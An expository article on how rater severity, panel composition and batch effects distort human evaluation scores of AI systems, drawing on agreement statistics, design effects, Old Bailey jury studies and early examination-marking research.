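# Disagreement among human raters and batch effects in the evaluation of AI outputs

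## What a score contains: the item, the rater and the batch

In human evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), people score, label or compare what AI systems produce, such as chatbot answers, translations or recorded conversations. Developers use it to choose between systems and to track one system over time. The people scoring, called raters or graders, disagree with one another. Some of this disagreement is random and averages out as scores accumulate, but some is systematic. Some raters mark harder than others on nearly everything. A batch is a set of outputs that the same people judge together, and its scores all reflect who those people were and the circumstances in which they judged. A batch effect is a difference between the scores of two batches that comes from how people judged them rather than from the outputs. Courts and examination boards faced the same problem long before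 AI evaluation, since a verdict or a mark depends partly on who sits on the panel.

Suppose a company wants to know which of two chatbots, A and B, gives better medical answers. It hires two panels of doctors. One panel grades 400 answers from A on a scale of 1 to 5, and the other grades 400 answers from B. The chatbots are equally good, and both would average 3.6 if every doctor in the country graded every answer. But the first panel includes a couple of strict markers and scores 0.2 points below doctors in general, while the second scores 0.2 points above. A therefore averages 3.4 and B averages 3.8, so the company picks B. The difference will be statistically significant in an ordinary test on 400 answers per chatbot, because the test doesn't account for chance in which doctors ended up on each panel.

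Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, warn of exactly this mistake, and an earlier experiment shows it happening with texts that were certainly of equal quality, because they were the same texts. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to grade 200 human-written stories, and ran the identical task on three days with new workers each time. The average score for relevance to the story's prompt, out of 5, was 3.71, then 3.71, then 3.46. The last figure was significantly lower than the other two. Had the third day's stories come from a new story generator, a drop of 0.25 would have looked like a loss of quality. (The experiment cannot separate the day from the workers, since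 both changed at once.)

### The score equation

To keep the sources of a score apart, write it as a sum:

y = overall mean + item quality + rater severity + batch effect + rater-by-item interaction + noise

The overall mean is the average score if every rater in the pool were to grade every item. Item quality is how far one answer lies above or below that mean. A system's quality is the average item quality of its answers, and it is normally all the evaluator wants to know from the equation.

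Rater severity is a rater's habitual strictness. The equation adds this term, so a harsh rater has a negative value. (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish subtract severity, so their harsh raters have positive values, but the meaning is the same.) The batch effect is whatever the scores in one batch have in common beyond the habits of the individual raters. It could come from a persuasive panel member who talks the others into a strict reading of the instructions, or from raters getting tired over a long afternoon.

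The interaction term is one rater's particular reaction to one item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, a study of how to assign professional translators to machine translations, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) give the example of a rater with strict stylistic preferences in one subject area. Such a rater may be average on everything else. Noise is the remainder, including any change in the score if the same rater graded the same answer again next week. A study can separate interaction from noise only if the same rater grades the same item more than once.

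For example, an answer might score 4.0 when the overall mean is 3.5. The answer is better than average (+0.6), the rater is strict (−0.4), the panel was stricter than usual (−0.2), the rater favors this topic (+0.3) and noise adds 0.2. Anyone who sees only the 4.0 cannot recover the +0.6. Patterns across many scores can help, provided the items were assigned to raters in a way that lets these effects be separated.

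Shorter versions of the equation are common. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) study an AI agent that conducts job interviews, and they write each score as the agent's current state plus the reviewer's severity plus noise. Two of their reviewers, scoring recordings from the same batches, differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes methods that educational researchers use to separate the parts of such sums. Generalizability theory divides the variance in scores into separate components for raters, tasks and occasions, and the many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's severity separately from the quality of the work.

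### Three meanings of "batch"

Researchers use the word for different things, and the differences matter because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A batch can be a set of items rated by the same people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 107,620 social media comments in which each group of people rated a different set of 20 comments. Riley and colleagues call such a set a "bucket". Most of the batch effect here is the average severity of the raters in the group.

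A batch can also be a session. The same panel may rate items on Monday and again on Thursday, and apply a different standard the second time because of an argument about the instructions in between. Because the raters are the same, their habitual severity doesn't change, so a shift in scores between sessions must have another source, which could be the items.

A batch can also be the set of items a rater sees on one screen. When Karpinska and colleagues showed workers one story at a time, the workers gave similar average scores to human-written stories and to stories from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt on one screen, they scored the human stories significantly higher. The researchers think that seeing the two together lets workers calibrate their ratings. A score from a shared screen is therefore partly a comparison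 with the other item, and hiring more raters does not change that if they all see the same pair.

Zhang and Esposito use "batch" to mean a group of interviews from roughly the same fortnight. Their estimate for each batch therefore includes the agent's own improvement, which they want to measure, whereas the batch effect in the score equation above is a nuisance.

### Who grades what

How raters are assigned to items determines whether severity can be separated from quality. In this example, three systems, A, B and C, are equally good. Of the three raters, R1 marks 0.4 below average, R2 marks 0.4 above and R3 is exactly average. The example leaves out noise, so each cell shows the average score a rater gives to a system's answers. In a crossed design, every rater grades every system.

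| Crossed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| R2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| R3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The raters differ a great deal, but this does no harm, since each system averages 3.6. In a nested design, each system has its own rater.

| Nested | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3.2 | – | – |
| R2 | – | 4.0 | – |
| R3 | – | – | 3.6 |

B now leads A by 0.8. This gap could come entirely from differences in how strict the raters are, or entirely from B being better. Both explanations fit these numbers exactly, so no statistical method can distinguish them without information from outside the grid.

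A connected design leaves cells empty but links all the systems through shared raters.

| Connected | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | – |
| R2 | – | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| R3 | – | – | 3.6 |

The raw averages of 3.2 for A, 3.6 for B and 3.8 for C are still wrong. Because R1 and R2 both graded B, we can see that R2 marks 0.8 higher than R1. Subtracting 0.8 from R2's score for C puts all three systems at 3.2 on R1's scale. A and C can be compared only through B, since no single rater graded both. Real scores contain noise, so every link in such a chain adds error, and a chain that relies on only a few shared items is weak. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish likewise note that collecting several ratings per item is not enough if one group of raters scores items that nobody else rates.

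Real evaluations use all of these designs and sometimes combine them. DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that Pandita and colleagues use, is fully crossed because all 123 raters judged every conversation for safety. Riley and colleagues' English–German data has seven buckets of documents, with three raters per bucket and three buckets per rater, so shared raters link the whole set. Their English–Chinese data has two buckets and six raters, and no rater worked on both buckets, so no shared rater links the documents in one to those in the other. Differences in rater severity can therefore distort comparisons between documents in different buckets, but not comparisons between translation systems, because the same three raters graded every system's output within each bucket.

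So the useful thing to ask of a design is whether it is crossed with respect to the comparison at hand. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) offers another case. Two of four raters scored each simulated consultation, which falls short of full crossing, but every rater scored both AI and human consultations. In 115 pairs the same rater had scored both versions of the same case, and the AI came out ahead in 107 of them. A strict rater is strict on both sides of such a pair, so habitual severity cannot produce that result. (A rater's preference for the AI's style could.)

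### Measuring agreement

Evaluators usually report how much their raters agree, but the common statistics measure different things. Raw agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same, such as the share of 100 chatbot answers that both raters sort into the same category, acceptable or unacceptable. This statistic is easy to understand but also easy to inflate.

| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: unacceptable |
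|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: acceptable | 91 | 4 |
| Rater 1: unacceptable | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 answers out of 100, which sounds excellent. But each rater accepts 95% of everything. Two people who never read the answers and guessed at those rates would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters cover:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

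A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give, so 0.16 is poor. It is low because, of the nine answers in the grid that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only one. If the goal is to find bad answers, kappa is the better measure. But these two raters do fine for estimating the overall acceptance rate, since both accepted 95% of the answers.

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea from the side of disagreement:

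α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat a three-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. For the grid above, it is also 0.16. On scales with many points, alpha can be higher where exact agreement is lower. On one day of Karpinska and colleagues' experiment, all three workers gave the same coherence score to 16.5% of the stories and the same relevance score to 10%, but alpha was 0.14 for coherence and 0.27 for relevance.

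Lopsided scores have the same effect in real data on AI systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings of machine-written news summaries on a 7-point scale, where raters gave many 7s. For factual accuracy, pairs of raters agreed exactly 68.5% of the time, but kappa (in a version that penalises large gaps more heavily) was only 0.50. For content coverage, exact agreement was substantially lower, but kappa was almost the same, at 0.48. Judged by exact agreement alone, the accuracy ratings would have seemed much more reliable than the coverage ratings.

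The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It is the share of the total variance that scores from the same group have in common. When a group is all the ratings of one item, a high ICC is desirable because it means that differences between scores mostly reflect differences between items. Versions of the ICC treat rater severity differently. Suppose one rater gives three answers 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. A version that measures only consistency gives 1, because both raters rank and space the answers identically. A version that counts the constant gap as error gives 0.67. The gap is harmless in a crossed comparison of systems, but when each rater grades a different system, it can decide the result, and an evaluator who reports only the consistency version omits it.

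Agreement on single items is also a poor guide to agreement on systems. Riley and colleagues compared pairs of raters by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. When their English–Chinese raters ranked the translation systems on single documents, tau averaged 0.29. When the rankings covered all the documents that both raters had graded, it was 0.85. For English–German the figures were 0.40 and 0.69. Noise and individual taste largely average out over many documents. A rater's severity does not, but it could not change these rankings because each rater graded every system.

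### The design effect

Scores can also be grouped by panel instead of by item. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials*, a guide for medical researchers, defines the intraclass correlation ρ for this case as the between-group variance divided by the sum of the between-group and within-group variances. Medical and educational trials treat whole clinics or classrooms, and the pupils in one classroom share a teacher much as the items in one batch share a panel. A high ρ is undesirable here, because the similarity among a batch's scores comes mostly from their shared panel.

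The arithmetic is short. Take m scores, each with variance σ². If they are independent, their mean has variance σ²/m. If every pair of them is correlated at ρ, then each score also overlaps with the m − 1 others, and the variance of the mean grows to (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term that the survey statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

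The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent items that would estimate the mean with the same precision. If six panels each grade 50 of the 300 items from one system, and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 and the effective sample size is 300 / 5.9, or about 51. That is a reduction of about five-sixths, even though differences between panels account for only a tenth of the variance.

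*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations in practice between 0.00 and 0.20, though with a very wide range, so 0.1 is within the usual values. That figure comes from outside AI evaluation and is only a rough guide. At ρ = 0.05 the same 300 items count as 87, and at 0.2 as 28. Even modest correlations have a large effect when groups are large. In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) calculate a design effect of 1.95 for classes of 20 with ρ = 0.05, which nearly doubles the number of students a trial needs. They describe failing to make this correction as a particularly common error in their field.

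The number of panels matters more than the number of items. Spreading the same 300 items over 30 panels, with 10 items each, lowers the design effect to 1.9 and raises the effective sample to 158. With six panels, the 300 items give an effective sample of 51, and adding more items can't raise it above 6 / 0.1 = 60.

### Why more items do not help

The same thing happens when comparing two systems. Suppose each system has its own two panels, and each panel grades 200 items. Panel severity varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. All other variation, including real differences between answers, has a standard deviation of 1 point and counts as noise.

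The average for one system then has a variance of 0.3²/2 from its two panels plus 1²/400 from its 400 items, or 0.045 + 0.0025 = 0.0475. The difference between the systems has twice that variance, 0.095. Its standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimated difference) is the square root of 0.095, about 0.31. The panels account for about 95% of the variance.

If two panels instead grade both systems, each taking 200 items from A and 200 from B, the total is still 800 gradings. Each panel's severity now affects both averages equally and cancels in the difference. The remaining variance is 2 × 1/400 = 0.005, which gives a standard error of about 0.07.

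| Panels per system | Items per system for each panel | Standard error, separate panels | Standard error, same panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

With separate panels, using ten times as many items reduces the standard error only from 0.31 to 0.30. Splitting the original 400 items among eight panels instead nearly halves it. This effect is well known to trial designers. The protocol *Reconciling research and implementation in micro health insurance experiments in India* notes that the smallest effect a study can detect depends heavily on the number of groups and much less on their size.

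An analyst who treats the 800 scores as independent will get a standard error of about 0.07 for the separate-panel design too, when the true value is 0.31. If panel effects follow a bell curve, two equally good systems will then appear "significantly" different in the usual 5% test about 65% of the time. A valid test would treat the four panel averages as the data. With so few averages, the systems would have to differ by about 1.3 points for the result to be significant. That gap is so large on a 5-point scale that the study can barely answer the question.

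All of this assumes that panel effects are additive, so a panel that is 0.3 points harsh on one system is 0.3 points harsh on the other. When they aren't, sharing panels removes only part of the panel effect. If each panel also leans for or against each system, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, the standard error with shared panels rises from 0.07 to 0.12, and adding items cannot reduce it below 0.10.

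Zhang and Esposito could test additivity because two of their reviewers overlapped in nine batches. One reviewer was harsher in all nine, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, and a statistical test rejected a constant gap (p = 0.015). They call additivity a good approximation for movement over months but a poor one for the level of any single batch. The gap also depended heavily on what the reviewers were scoring. It was 1.40 standard deviations for the agent's response delays, where someone must decide how long a pause is too long, and 0.13 for the structure of the conversation. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, in what they describe as a proof of concept, found that the same rater's estimated severity varied from one summarisation system to another, a departure from additivity that a crossed design does not remove.

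The ends of the scale also distort comparisons between systems. A lenient panel cannot score an answer above 5, so when one system's answers are nearly all excellent and the other's are middling, leniency raises the weaker system's scores more and narrows the gap. Shifting all of a panel's scores by the same amount does not restore the gap.

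## Juries and committees: how far the verdict depends on the panel

In eighteenth-century London, one jury heard dozens of trials in a row. Its verdicts form a batch in two of the senses above, since the same people reached them all in the same sitting. Randi Hjalmarsson, an economist who studies juries, described the routine of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, on the podcast *Probable Causation* (Episode 31, 2020). The court held perhaps six to eight sessions a year, and jurors had to attend for one to three weeks. For at least part of the period they had no room to retire to, so they huddled in court and announced each verdict as soon as the trial ended. Trials in the early 1800s lasted about eight minutes on average, according to anecdotal evidence.

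A conviction even for pickpocketing could carry the death penalty, and the main alternative was transportation to a penal colony. If the panel or the order of cases affected jury verdicts with this much at stake, they may well also affect how people grade chatbot answers.

### The Old Bailey verdicts

Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2019), in *Path Dependency in Jury Decision Making*, analysed more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 juries. They took the cases from printed reports of the court's sessions and coded the jurors' names by hand to tell the juries apart. *Jury verdicts*, their own summary of the work in Microeconomic Insights, dates the cases to 1751–1808 and gives a conviction rate of 63%. The analysis covers only juries that heard at least 20 trials, and these heard 42 on average. The totals average only about 30 verdicts per jury, so they probably include juries that heard fewer than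 20 trials.

A defendant whose case followed a conviction by the same jury had a 69% chance of conviction, compared with 59% after an acquittal. Part of this gap could come from the previous verdict, if convicting one person makes a jury readier to convict the next. But a gap would also appear if juries ignored their earlier cases and some were just harsher than others. Suppose half of all juries convict 73% of defendants and the other half convict 53%, which makes 63% overall. A jury that has just convicted someone is more likely to be one of the harsh ones, so its next defendant has a 64.6% chance of conviction, compared with 60.3% after an acquittal. The difference is 4.3 points even though no case influenced another.

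Bindler and Hjalmarsson used jury fixed effects, which give each jury its own baseline conviction rate, to separate the two explanations. They tested whether a jury convicts more often than its own baseline right after a conviction. A jury that is harsh all week has a high baseline, so its harshness isn't counted as an effect of the previous case. They also controlled for the type of offence and other recorded features of each case.

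Fixed effects introduce a small error of their own. If a jury convicts in 26 of its 42 cases, setting aside one conviction leaves 25 convictions in 41 cases (61.0%), while setting aside one acquittal leaves 26 in 41 (63.4%). The conviction rate in a jury's other cases is therefore slightly lower when the case set aside is a conviction. With 42 trials per jury, the method would produce an estimated effect of about −2.4 points even if no real effect existed. Bindler and Hjalmarsson therefore treat the fixed-effects estimate as a lower bound. Their upper bound comes from an ordinary regression without jury baselines, which wrongly includes lasting differences between juries in the estimate.

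The lower and upper bounds on the increase in the chance of conviction after a guilty verdict are 6.7% and 14.1%. These look like relative increases, since 14.1 percentage points would exceed the raw gap of 10. On a base of 63%, they are about 4 and 9 percentage points. Other estimation methods mostly gave results between the two bounds.

### Was the order of cases random?

The order of the trials matters because if the clerks had grouped strong cases together, convictions would have followed convictions whatever the jurors did. The economists first checked the printed order against the court's own books. They then used runs tests, which count unbroken stretches of the same kind of case. For example, the sequence man, man, woman, woman, man has three runs. A computer can shuffle a jury's list many times, and if the real list has far fewer runs than the shuffled versions, somebody probably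 sorted the cases.

For the vast majority of juries, the order of cases looked random by type of offence, by the defendant's sex and by whether the offence was capital. This is only limited reassurance, because a runs test on about 42 cases can miss mild sorting and can't detect sorting by anything the reports don't record, such as the strength of the evidence. Bindler and Hjalmarsson think it unlikely that the court knew enough about the cases in advance to sort them that way.

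The pattern of the effect also counts against a hidden common cause. In an earlier summary, *Path dependency in jury decision making*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) consider a shock that affects a jury's mood across many cases, such as a hot courtroom. Such a shock should link a verdict to several earlier ones, but they found a link only to the most recent one. The effect also remained after they controlled for when in the session a case was heard.

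### Testing for harsh and lenient juries

Fixed effects remove the lasting differences between juries, but an evaluator who compares batches wants to know how large those differences are. The simplest test looks at the spread of conviction rates. If every jury had the same 63% tendency to convict and heard 42 cases, its conviction rate would still vary by luck. The standard deviation of that variation is

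√(0.63 × 0.37 / 42) = 0.075, or about 7.5 percentage points.

One jury at 56% and another at 70% are therefore no evidence of anything, since each lies within one standard deviation of the average. The evidence has to come from all the juries together. Luck and real differences add up as variances:

observed variance = chance variance + variance of real tendencies

If the rates of many juries had a standard deviation of 10 points, for instance, and luck alone would produce 7.5, the juries' real tendencies would have a standard deviation of √(10² − 7.5²), or about 6.6 points. This works well with 900 juries, because luck alone would put the observed standard deviation between about 7.1 and 7.8 points in 95% of datasets, and even a small excess would show. With ten panels the range is roughly 4.1 to 10.8 points, so real differences of 6 points could easily go unnoticed. Someone evaluating AI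 outputs with ten panels who finds no excess spread has learned little about whether the panels differ.

The raw gap at the Old Bailey gives an upper limit on how much juries really differed. If juries differ in their tendencies and nothing else links one verdict to the next, the gap equals the variance of those tendencies divided by 0.63 × 0.37. A gap of 10 points then implies a standard deviation of about 15 points. The previous verdict itself accounts for some of the gap, so the true standard deviation should be lower.

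Excess spread could also have other causes. Juries from the City of London and from the surrounding county of Middlesex both sat at the Old Bailey, and their cases may have differed. The runs tests can't settle this, because they examine the order of cases within a jury's list and not how the court divided cases among juries. An analyst would have to compare juries that drew from the same pool of cases, or compare each jury's convictions with the number expected from its mix of offences.

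The influence of the previous case also widens the spread, because streaks push some juries' totals up and others' down. Even if all juries started with identical tendencies, an effect of 4 to 9 points would raise the standard deviation from 7.5 to between 7.8 and 8.1 points. In terms of the effective sample size from the previous section, 42 such verdicts are equivalent to about 35 to 39 independent ones. Lasting differences between juries reduce the effective sample size more, because they affect all 42 verdicts, whereas a streak fades after a case or two. If juries' real tendencies had a standard deviation of only 5 points, 42 verdicts from one jury would be as informative about the overall conviction rate as 29 verdicts from 29 different juries.

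### Assimilation, contrast and the gambler's fallacy

Psychologists have several accounts of how one case could affect the next, some predicting that a conviction makes another more likely and others that it makes another less likely. Under assimilation, jurors notice what a case has in common with the last one and treat the two alike, so convictions follow convictions. Under contrast, they notice the differences. A minor theft looks even more minor after a violent robbery, and a conviction makes the next one less likely. The gambler's fallacy predicts the same effect as contrast, because people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance. A jury that has convicted five defendants in a row may expect the sixth to be innocent before hearing any evidence.

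Bindler and Hjalmarsson favor assimilation as the explanation for their effect. It came mostly from pairs of similar cases heard one after the other, as it would if jurors were trying to be consistent. Experienced jurors showed it as much as new ones. Emotion may also have played a part, because a capital case had an influence beyond its verdict. After hearing a capital case, juries were more likely to convict the next defendant of a lesser offence, and convictions still followed convictions when a non-capital case came after a very different capital case.

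Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found the opposite pattern in three other groups of decision-makers. In their model of the fallacy, a judge who grants half of all applications imagines that the cases come from an urn of, say, ten balls, five marked "grant" and five "deny", and that nobody puts the balls back. After one grant, four of the remaining nine balls say "grant", so the judge starts the next case expecting a 44% chance of a grant instead of 50%. After two grants, the figure is three in eight, or 38%. The judge then combines the evidence with this mistaken expectation. Under this model, the bias should be larger after a streak, in cases with unclear evidence, and among judges whose approval rates are near 50%.

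The asylum judges worked in American courts, each of which assigned cases to its judges at random. The judges took cases in order of arrival, and the researchers controlled for the recent approval rates of other judges in the same court in case the applications had changed. Judges were more likely to deny asylum after granting it. The researchers estimate that the gambler's fallacy reversed up to 2% of decisions, though they can't tell which ones because nobody knows the correct answer in an asylum case.

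A field experiment with the loan officers in India allowed a stricter test, because the experimenters randomised the order of real loan applications and knew how good each loan was. The officers had no quota to fill and knew that their decisions would not affect anyone's loan. Even so, among officers with middling approval rates who received flat pay, the fallacy reversed up to 9% of decisions. Strong rewards for accuracy and more time spent on the application both reduced the effect.

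The researchers had measurements of where each baseball pitch went, so they could compare umpires' calls on pitches in the same location. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The effect was twice as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. It was just as strong after an obvious and correct call, so umpires probably weren't just compensating one team for a doubtful decision.

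Contrast could produce the same alternation, and it is harder to rule out. If contrast were the cause, an unusually strong application should hurt the next applicant more than a borderline one would, even when the judge approved both. Chen and colleagues found no such difference among asylum judges or loan officers, and in 2014 they considered contrast an unlikely main cause. In the abstract of a later version, they write that they cannot completely rule it out.

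The opposite signs don't seem to come from the statistics. Ignoring lasting differences between decision-makers makes decisions look more alike than they are, which would make the effect Chen and colleagues found look smaller. Fixed effects make neighboring decisions look less alike, which shrinks the effect Bindler and Hjalmarsson found. The two effects are also similar in size. Chen and colleagues calculate the share of reversed decisions as 2 × effect × a × (1 − a), where a is the overall approval rate. With the Old Bailey's 63% and an effect of 4 to 9 points, that share is 2% to 4% of verdicts, or roughly 500 to 1,100 of the 27,000.

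The difference may lie in the setting. Jurors had to agree with one another and announce their verdicts in public minutes apart, so treating similar thefts differently would have been conspicuous. Asylum judges decided alone. But similarity strengthened the effect in the asylum courts as well, in the opposite direction, so a wish for consistency between similar cases can't be universal. For someone planning an evaluation, the safe assumption is that order matters in a direction nobody can predict. Giving each rater a different random order stops the effect from favoring any one system, although it leaves the individual scores as distorted as before. (Crowd workers show effects of order and of items shown together as well.)

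### Who is in the jury pool

Verdicts can also differ because of who is on the jury. This is difficult to study because lawyers and judges may choose jurors to suit the case. If prosecutors kept women off juries in cases they expected to lose, a simple comparison would make all-male juries look lenient.

Hjalmarsson and her colleagues Shamena Anwar and Patrick Bayer avoided this problem in Florida by comparing jury pools instead of juries. The pool is the group of people who turn up at court on a given day, and its racial make-up varies from day to day. When the pool has no Black members, the jury can't have any either, whatever the lawyers want. In the Probable Causation interview, Hjalmarsson reported that juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants significantly more often than white defendants. With even one Black person in the pool, the gap disappeared. In the same trials,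 older jurors were more likely to convict.

Women first became eligible in practice for English juries in 1921. In *A Jury of Her Peers*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2017) compared verdicts before and after that date in more than 3,000 cases at London's Old Bailey from 1918 to 1926. More than half of the juries in 1921 included a woman, as did more than 80% over the following years. Men still made up over 80% of jurors.

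The overall conviction rate did not change significantly. Underneath, verdicts moved a long way in opposite directions.

| Cases | Change in conviction rate after women joined the pool |
|---|---|
| All cases together | No significant change |
| Sex offences | +16 percentage points |
| Property crimes | −10 percentage points |
| Violent crimes | −13 percentage points |

In violent crime cases, the victim's sex made almost no difference to the conviction rate before the change. Afterwards, the rate was 20 percentage points higher when the victim was a woman rather than a man.

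In the score equation, the new jurors changed the interaction between panel and case but left average severity about the same. An analyst who checked only the overall conviction rate would have concluded that the two kinds of jury were interchangeable. Similarly, two rater pools can give chatbots the same average score but react differently to medical advice or jokes, for example. A company that matched its panels on average severity would miss this difference, and a chatbot that received more questions of one kind would score higher or lower because of it. A later section discusses whose judgments a rater pool should represent.

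The London comparison has the weakness of a nested design, since all-male pools supplied every jury before 1921 and mixed pools supplied every jury after it. Any other change around 1921 would look like an effect of women jurors. Anwar and colleagues found no other change in policy, and no change in guilty pleas or sentence length. They found that the mix of charges shifted slightly in one of the two courtrooms, and they controlled for the charges in detail.

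The court often kept the same jury for several trials, which provided a second source of evidence. Lawyers might have picked a jury with the first case in mind, but they had less chance to tailor it to later cases. In violent crime cases with a carried-over jury, the number of women on the jury was unrelated to the victim's sex. Yet juries with more women still convicted more often when the victim was a woman, compared with when the victim was a man. This supports the main result without relying on the date of the reform.

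Other studies find weaker effects of jury composition, or none. Anwar and colleagues describe the results of mock-jury experiments as inconsistent, and an earlier study of 500 trials in Birmingham found that jury composition had no effect on verdicts. But most of this research compares juries that already include both men and women, and the effect of having seven women rather than six may well be too small to detect. In Sweden, where a judge sits with three lay judges nominated by political parties, Anwar and colleagues found that lay judges from the feminist Vänster party were more likely to vote for conviction when the victim of a violent crime was female.

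### Does deliberation even things out?

Jurors discuss a case before they decide it, and discussion sometimes corrects for an unusual draw of jurors. Anwar and colleagues recount an experiment in which real English jurors heard a mock trial of a man accused of injuring another man. Women were more likely than men to vote for conviction at the start, but they were also more likely to change their minds, and by the final vote the difference between women's and men's votes was no longer significant.

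More often the first vote settles the matter. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, a review of 206 studies, call this one of the most widely replicated findings in jury research. The original evidence comes from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who led a large American jury project in the 1950s and interviewed jurors from 225 trials after the verdict. In over 90% of the trials, the majority on the first ballot got its way. (The jurors were recalling the vote afterwards, and may have remembered it as closer to the outcome than it was.)

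If first majorities usually win, the verdict depends heavily on which people happen to sit on the jury. Suppose that 60% of the people in the pool would vote to convict in a certain case, and that two juries of 12 come from this pool at random. The chance that one jury starts with a majority for conviction and the other with a majority for acquittal is 21%. The figures for other cases, and for panels of three, follow from the same binomial calculation:

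| Share of the pool that would convict | Two panels of 3 start on opposite sides | Two juries of 12 start on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 46% | 21% |
| 80% | 19% | 1% |

Part of the advantage of a jury of 12 is that it can tie, which happens 23% of the time in the first row, but the main pattern doesn't depend on ties. The choice of panel hardly matters when most people in the pool agree, especially if the panel is large, but when the pool is divided, a panel of three is almost as unpredictable as a single person. A 2–1 decision and a 3–0 decision also look identical in the data unless someone records the individual votes.

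At the Old Bailey, the same 12 jurors heard dozens of cases, so if most of them were inclined to convict, defendants faced that majority throughout the session.

### When a judge and a jury decide the same case

Kalven and Zeisel came close to a crossed design. They asked trial judges which verdict they favored in about 3,500 civil and criminal trials and compared the answers with the juries' verdicts.

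Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials. The jury was more lenient in 19% and more severe in 3%. This imbalance is more informative than the rate of agreement. If judges and juries applied the same standard and differed only in how they read particular cases, each would be harsher about equally often, and the 22% of trials in which they disagreed would split into about 11% and 11%. The actual split leaves a net difference of 16 percentage points, which is severity in the sense of the score equation. A court that moved all its trials from juries to judges would reach much harsher outcomes on the same cases.

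*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, a later study of records from more than 300 criminal trials in four places, reports agreement of over 70%, close to the original figure from the 1950s. Juries were again much more likely to acquit when the judge would have convicted than to convict when the judge would have acquitted.

Both studies compare a single professional with a group of laypeople, so they are a poor guide to how often two ordinary juries would disagree. They are closer to the case of an AI company replacing a panel of hired raters with one in-house expert. Even with 78% raw agreement, if the expert differs from the panel as judges differed from juries, the share of answers rated acceptable will shift by 16 points as soon as the company makes the switch, even though the chatbot is the same.

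## Examination marking and the first models of rater error, 1888 to 1989

Examination boards often have two people mark the same script (a candidate's written answers), which gives them direct evidence of disagreement. In 1888 the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth published "The Statistics of Examinations", an estimate of how much results depend on which of several equally competent examiners marks the work. He explained the mathematics in *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), where he assumed that different examiners' marks for the same piece of work scatter in a stable pattern, much as repeated measurements of a star do.

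Edgeworth first tested averaging on guesses. He asked 96 people to guess his weight, and their average was exactly right, at 10 stone 11 pounds. Then he asked how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a gold sovereign. The median of 80 answers was about 50, and one person said 20,000, but the correct answer is 6. Averaging removes independent errors but not an error that most people share. Nobody can measure the quality of a piece of Latin prose directly, as they can measure weight, so Edgeworth defined its "true mark" as the average that an unlimited number of competent examiners would give it.

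Twenty-eight examiners marked one such piece of Latin prose. The typical difference between two of them was 20% of the average mark. (Typical here means the square root of the average squared difference.) For English composition he had two examiners' marks on 400 pieces, and the typical difference was 67 marks where the average mark was 227. One examiner was about 20 marks more generous than the other throughout. Edgeworth called this constant gap a "personal equation", a term from astronomy, and took it out:

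√(67² − 20²) = 64

Removing the constant gap in severity between these two examiners reduced their typical difference only from 67 to 64, which is 28% of the average mark. Severity accounted for 9% of the squared differences, and most of the disagreement was about particular essays. Edgeworth suggested that the constant gap perhaps shouldn't count at all, because it affects all candidates equally and leaves their order unchanged, but that holds only if the same examiner marks everyone.

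Edgeworth then estimated how many candidates owed their success to the choice of examiners. In one competition, 171 people sat about ten papers each for 50 government clerkships. He assumed an error of 15% per paper, the lowest he had observed in any subject, and allowed for errors partly cancelling out over the ten papers. A second set of equally competent examiners would probably have replaced about 7 of the 50 winners. Only 17 were "safe", meaning the odds against losing their place were about 100 to 1.

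### One paper, 142 teachers

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of the same two English papers to 200 American high school teachers. According to Brimi's replication of the study, *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (2011), Starch and Elliott analysed 142 replies, and the marks for a single paper ranged over as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100. The pupil's own teacher had passed one of the papers, but 22 of the other teachers failed it.

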